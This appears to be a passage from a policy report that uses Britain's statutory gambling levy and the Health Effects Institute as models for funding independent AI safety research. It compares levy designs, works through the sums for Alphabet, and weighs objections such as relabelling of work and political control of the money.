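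Before 2025, every licensed gambling company in Britain had to contribute each year to research, prevention or treatment of gambling harm, but the regulator, the Gambling Commission, had no power to set the amount. The Gambling Act 2005 allowed ministers to impose a levy, but none did so for almost 20 years.

Voluntary payments grew from about £10 million in 2019 to about £50 million in 2023, according to the *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy* (2023) by the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which is responsible for gambling policy. Most of the growth came from the largest companies, which had promised in July 2019, after meetings with the culture secretary, to raise their contributions from 0.1% to 1% over four years. In 2022–23 the industry gave more than £53 million. Over £46 million of it went to one charity, GambleAware, which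 paid other organisations for treatment, prevention and research.

The government replaced this system even though its income had grown fivefold. DCMS's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) explains that many companies weren't paying their fair share and that people thought the industry had too much influence over the money. This suspicion led NHS England to refuse £1.2 million a year for its specialist gambling clinics from April 2022, because the money was a voluntary gift from the industry.

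The industry's trade body had also offered to extend the 1% rate to all its online members, but the government still chose a levy. Larger voluntary payments may have delayed the law, since nearly six years passed between the 2019 promise and the levy, but nobody can tell whether ministers would otherwise have acted sooner.

The levy began on 6 April 2025, according to the Gambling Commission's *Statutory Gambling Levy*. Companies pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, which is customers' stakes minus the winnings paid out. The rate is 1.1% for online gambling, 0.5% for casinos and betting shops, 0.2% for bingo halls and 0.1% for a few other licences. DCMS set different rates because some kinds of gambling have a stronger link to harm and others have higher fixed costs.

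DCMS expected the levy to raise £90 million to £100 million a year. It raised just under £120 million in the first year, according to DCMS's *Statutory gambling levy*. That was more than twice the total from voluntary contributions in 2022–23. Half of the money is for treatment, 30% for prevention and 20% for research.

The research share comes to almost £24 million. The Gambling Commission has £2.8 million of levy money for its own research in 2026–27, and most of the rest goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British science. UKRI has used its share for a national evidence centre, partnerships between universities and local services, and dozens of short reviews of existing studies, on subjects such as limits on gambling advertising and sponsorship in sport. A gambling company would have little reason to pay for research on either subject, because the findings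 could lead to restrictions on its marketing.

The change was hard on charities that had depended on voluntary contributions. Some applicants for prevention grants learned the result 13 days before the new funding period began, according to Focus Gaming News' *Concerns raised over UK gambling levy rollout*. DCMS then set up three-month emergency grants for charities that had relied on industry money and failed to win levy funding (Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026)).

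GambleAware closed on 31 March 2026, after 20 years. On the same day Gamban, which makes software that blocks gambling sites, announced the end of a free service it ran with two partners. It told SBC News (2026) that the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), the government body in charge of prevention in England, wouldn't fund a limited company. By November, OHID had provisionally allocated Gamban £2.71 million (Evans, 2026, *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations*). These problems seem to come more from timing and administration than from the idea of a levy, but they still interrupted services.

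### An institute with two paymasters

The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the chief executives of vehicle companies launched the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in 1980. Three years earlier, Congress had amended the Clean Air Act to make the companies test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the EPA were on poor terms, and each side produced research to defend its own position. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) describes how the two sides' leaders agreed to look for a better approach.

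The Health Effects Institute (HEI) gets its core funding in roughly equal parts from the EPA and the worldwide vehicle industry, according to its *About HEI*. No law appears to set what each car maker pays, so the funding isn't a levy. But the legal duty to test came before HEI, so the companies were deciding how to get the research done, not whether it should be done. AI companies had no comparable duty when they set up the AI Safety Fund.

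The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors have to agree on HEI's board. The board then appoints two committees without consulting the sponsors. One chooses studies by open competition, and the other reviews the results. Sponsors can suggest priorities for the institute's five-year plans, but they have no part in choosing, supervising or reviewing a study. HEI publishes every result, together with the review committee's comments. It takes no position on policy, because its board worries that people would read later findings as a defence of earlier opinions.

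HEI's best-known test came in the late 1990s. In 1993, the Harvard Six Cities Study had found that the death rate was about 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the cleanest. A larger study, using data from the American Cancer Society, also linked fine particles in the air to early death. The EPA relied heavily on this research when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups attacked the studies and demanded the raw data, which the Harvard researchers had promised to keep confidential.

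According to DieselNet, the EPA, Congress and industry all asked HEI to settle the matter. A team under Daniel Krewski first audited a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. Among 250 sampled deaths, the auditors found two wrong dates and two wrong causes. The team then tested whether other statistical models or explanations would make the link disappear. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) broadly confirmed the original findings.

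The EPA had already set its limits, so the reanalysis supported an existing rule. But if Krewski's team had found serious errors, opponents of the limits would have had a strong case for repeal. Critics also found the result harder to dismiss because the car industry had helped to pay for the work.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) still produces findings that support regulating its sponsors. The *HEI Annual Report 2025* describes a study led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, which found that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns. The study also found that local measures against traffic jams seemed to have made little difference.

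None of this required a huge budget. The EPA's latest award to HEI is $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov, a database of government grants. That is $3 million a year, slightly less than the AI Safety Fund's yearly average. HEI expects the award to support 20 to 40 studies. Krewski's team could settle the argument over fine particles because it had the raw data and both sides had agreed on the referee. An AI institute would likewise need access to models and company records, and a law could require companies to provide that access along with the money.

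### Four designs for AI

A levy on AI companies could take a percentage of revenue or of research and development expense. Revenue is harder to disguise, and it grows as more people use a company's products. At the 1.1% rate of Britain's levy on online gambling, Anthropic would have owed about $179 million on its revenue for the first half of 2026. Research and development expense is more directly tied to the danger, because it pays for developing new models. But it also includes the company's own safety research, so the levy would slightly penalise the work it is meant to encourage.

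A tax on chips would collect the money when companies buy them. Gan notes that Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, should fund safety research. Jones raises the question at the end of a 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing AI risk. Chips are easy to count, and few companies make the best ones. The large technology companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. If half of that went on chips, a 0.1% tax would raise about $350 million.

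However, a chip tax would apply regardless of how the chips are used. A hospital that buys GPUs to read scans or a university safety group would pay the same rate as a company training a frontier model. A company that rents its chips, as Anthropic mostly does, would pay only indirectly, through higher rents.

A legislature could instead require companies to spend a minimum share of their own budgets or compute on safety. Scientists proposed a share of this kind in 2024, when they called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The money would stay inside the company, where researchers have the best access to unreleased models. But the company would also control it, so the requirement would not support independent research unless companies could meet it by giving to outsiders.

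Another possible weakness of a fixed share is that legislators have to choose it before they know how productive safety research will be. Gan tested this in the model of a dangerous period described earlier. Committing early to a constant share did only slightly worse than choosing the share once the facts were known, as long as safety work didn't also make models more capable. When it did, committing early made more of a difference, because this side effect changes what a given share costs and therefore which shares the regulator can afford. Much real safety work does improve the product, so this may be the usual case.

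The last design is a fee that pays for a regulator, as distinct from a levy. The Gambling Commission, for example, expects £29.9 million in licence fees in 2026–27, which pay for its ordinary supervision of companies, and it lists its £2.8 million of levy money for research separately. Fees may also pay for a little research, but a regulator that is short of staff will probably cut the research first.

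### What lawmakers have proposed

New York has gone furthest among American states, though with a fee rather than a research levy. The RAISE Act, in its final form, creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large AI developers and lets it charge them for its costs. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it isn't yet clear how much the office will collect or how it will use the money. The fee would presumably disappear if Congress overrode the RAISE Act, which both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft would do.

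California's SB 53, which is in force, includes a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, that researchers could use for work on safe AI. The plan depends on money from the state budget, not a charge on developers.

Some federal proposals would make companies spend money without creating a research fund. The outside evaluations in Anthropic's draft are more like a compulsory car inspection than a research levy, because each company would pay to have its own product checked and the money wouldn't fund the development of better checks.

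| Design | Nearest example for AI | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on revenue or research expense | None found in a bill | No law |
| Tax on chips to fund safety research | Jones's question | Academic suggestion |
| Minimum share of compute | AI Futures Project's 25% for safety research | Proposal by a research group |
| Fee for a regulator | New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 |

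The design most like Britain's gambling levy therefore has the least legislative support. One reason may be that American AI bills so far have mostly tried to require disclosure and testing by companies, which costs the state little. A research levy would need a new tax or charge, a body to spend the money and some agreement about what counts as safety research.

### A levy on Alphabet, worked through

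Alphabet's research and development expense in 2023, the year Google helped to set up the AI Safety Fund, was $45.4 billion. A levy would have raised:

0.1% × $45.4 billion = $45.4 million

1% × $45.4 billion = $454 million

In one year, the 0.1% levy on this one company would have raised nearly 14 times the AI Safety Fund's yearly average of about $3.3 million, and the higher levy about 136 times. The 0.1% levy would also have raised more that year than the $37.5 million in cash that all the company grant programmes have announced since 2023.

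A levy can fund other things besides research. If legislators copied the British split, research would get a fifth of the $45.4 million, or about $9.1 million. That is still almost three times the AI Safety Fund's yearly average, and it would come from one company paying the lowest rate considered here.

The 1% levy would probably raise too much at first. Alphabet's share alone would be nearly three times Resolution's $160 million grant, and if every large developer paid at the same rate, the field would struggle to spend the total well. A levy could start at 0.1% and rise on a published timetable, which would give universities time to create posts and train people. Britain considered phasing in its gambling levy but decided against it. The hurried grant decisions that followed suggest that the spending bodies might have done better if they had started work a year before the full sum arrived.

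### Objections

Companies might relabel ordinary work as safety research. This is a serious problem for a minimum share, since a company can honestly classify work that improves both safety and the product as either one. Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a job is training a model or serving customers, but telling safety research from capability research is much harder. A levy mostly avoids the problem because the money leaves the company and someone else decides what to fund. A smaller problem is that a levy of 1% of research expense gives a company a reason to record some researchers' pay as an operating cost, so revenue is the safer base.

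Exempting a company's internal safety research from the levy would bring back the relabelling problem, and the exemption isn't worth that at a rate of 1%. Without the exemption, a company that spends $100 million on its own safety work would owe $1 million more, which is unlikely to change its plans.

Companies would probably also pass some of the cost on to customers, but the amounts are small. Alphabet's revenue in 2023 was about $307 billion, so it could have recovered the whole $454 million by raising its prices by 0.15%. The effect on customers also depends on the form of the charge. In the model of AI providers and their clients discussed earlier, Tsoy finds that a fee for each unit of use raises the client's costs and reduces its use of AI, while a flat subscription doesn't affect how much the client produces. By the same logic, a levy on revenue would discourage use slightly. A fixed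 annual charge wouldn't, but it would be much harder on small companies.

It is also reasonable for customers to pay a little. If an AI product creates risks for people who never agreed to them, its price should include some of the cost of reducing those risks.

The burden on small firms depends on the threshold. DCMS first proposed exempting gambling companies with a yield below £500,000, but ultimately exempted only those that would owe £10 or less. Such a low threshold would be a poor choice for AI, where thousands of start-ups build products on other companies' models. A levy could apply only to companies that develop frontier models and only to revenue above, say, $500 million. At 1%, a company with revenue of $510 million would then owe $100,000. If the levy applied to all its revenue once it passed $500 million, the company would owe $5.1 million and would have a good reason to keep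 its revenue just below that threshold.

Limiting the levy to model developers would also avoid charging twice for the same service. British casinos complained that they would pay on several licences for one business. Without the limit, a travel agency that pays for a model and sells a chatbot service could owe the levy on its revenue, even though its provider had already paid the levy on the agency's fees.

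Political control of the money is a harder objection. The LabourList opinion piece *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026) complains that the government refused prevention grants to independent public-health charities on vague grounds, while approving older charities with reserves from years of industry funding. The November awards partly support this complaint. The largest, just over £4 million, went to GamCare, and YGAM received £3 million. Both had industry funding under the old system, but they also have long experience of the work, which is a good reason to fund them.

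People closer to the industry have the opposite worry. Dan Waugh of the consultancy Regulus Partners told SBC News that ideology might shape the research, and that policies which drive customers away from licensed gambling would shrink the levy. When asked about independence in March 2026, Twycross told Parliament on the government's behalf that expert public bodies make the day-to-day spending decisions under their own rules on conflicts of interest (*Gambling*, 2026). But DCMS, the department responsible for the gambling industry, still gives them strategic direction.

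For AI the danger is greater, because governments want AI companies to succeed and also buy their products. An administration that prefers working with the companies to regulating them could fill a levy board with people friendly to them, while a hostile one could use the board to pay for attacks on a company it disliked. HEI's rules reduce both risks, since neither sponsor can choose the board alone and the sponsors have no say over the committees. However, the EPA or the car makers could stop funding HEI if they disliked its results. A statutory levy would at least secure the industry's half of the funding.

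A government could also collect the levy and cut its own spending on safety research by the same amount. Ring-fencing, which Britain uses, stops ministers from spending levy money on roads, but it doesn't stop them from cutting another research budget. Legislators could ask the levy's board to report each year on public funding for the same subjects, which would make such a cut easy to see.

The last objection is that companies, or the public, may treat payment as permission. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found something similar in Israeli day-care centres. When some centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents saw extra time as something they could buy. Likewise, an AI company that pays 1% for safety research might feel that it has done its part, and a legislator might also think that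 it has.

A levy is less likely than a fine to become a payment for permission, because the company owes the same amount however carefully it behaves. The gambling levy doesn't seem to have protected the industry from tougher treatment by the government. On 1 April 2026, a year after the levy began, the Treasury raised the duty on online gaming from 21% to 40%. This is only one case, and raising a tax is different from restricting a product. To prevent an AI levy from replacing regulation, legislators could specify that paying it never counts as compliance with a rule on testing, release or liability.
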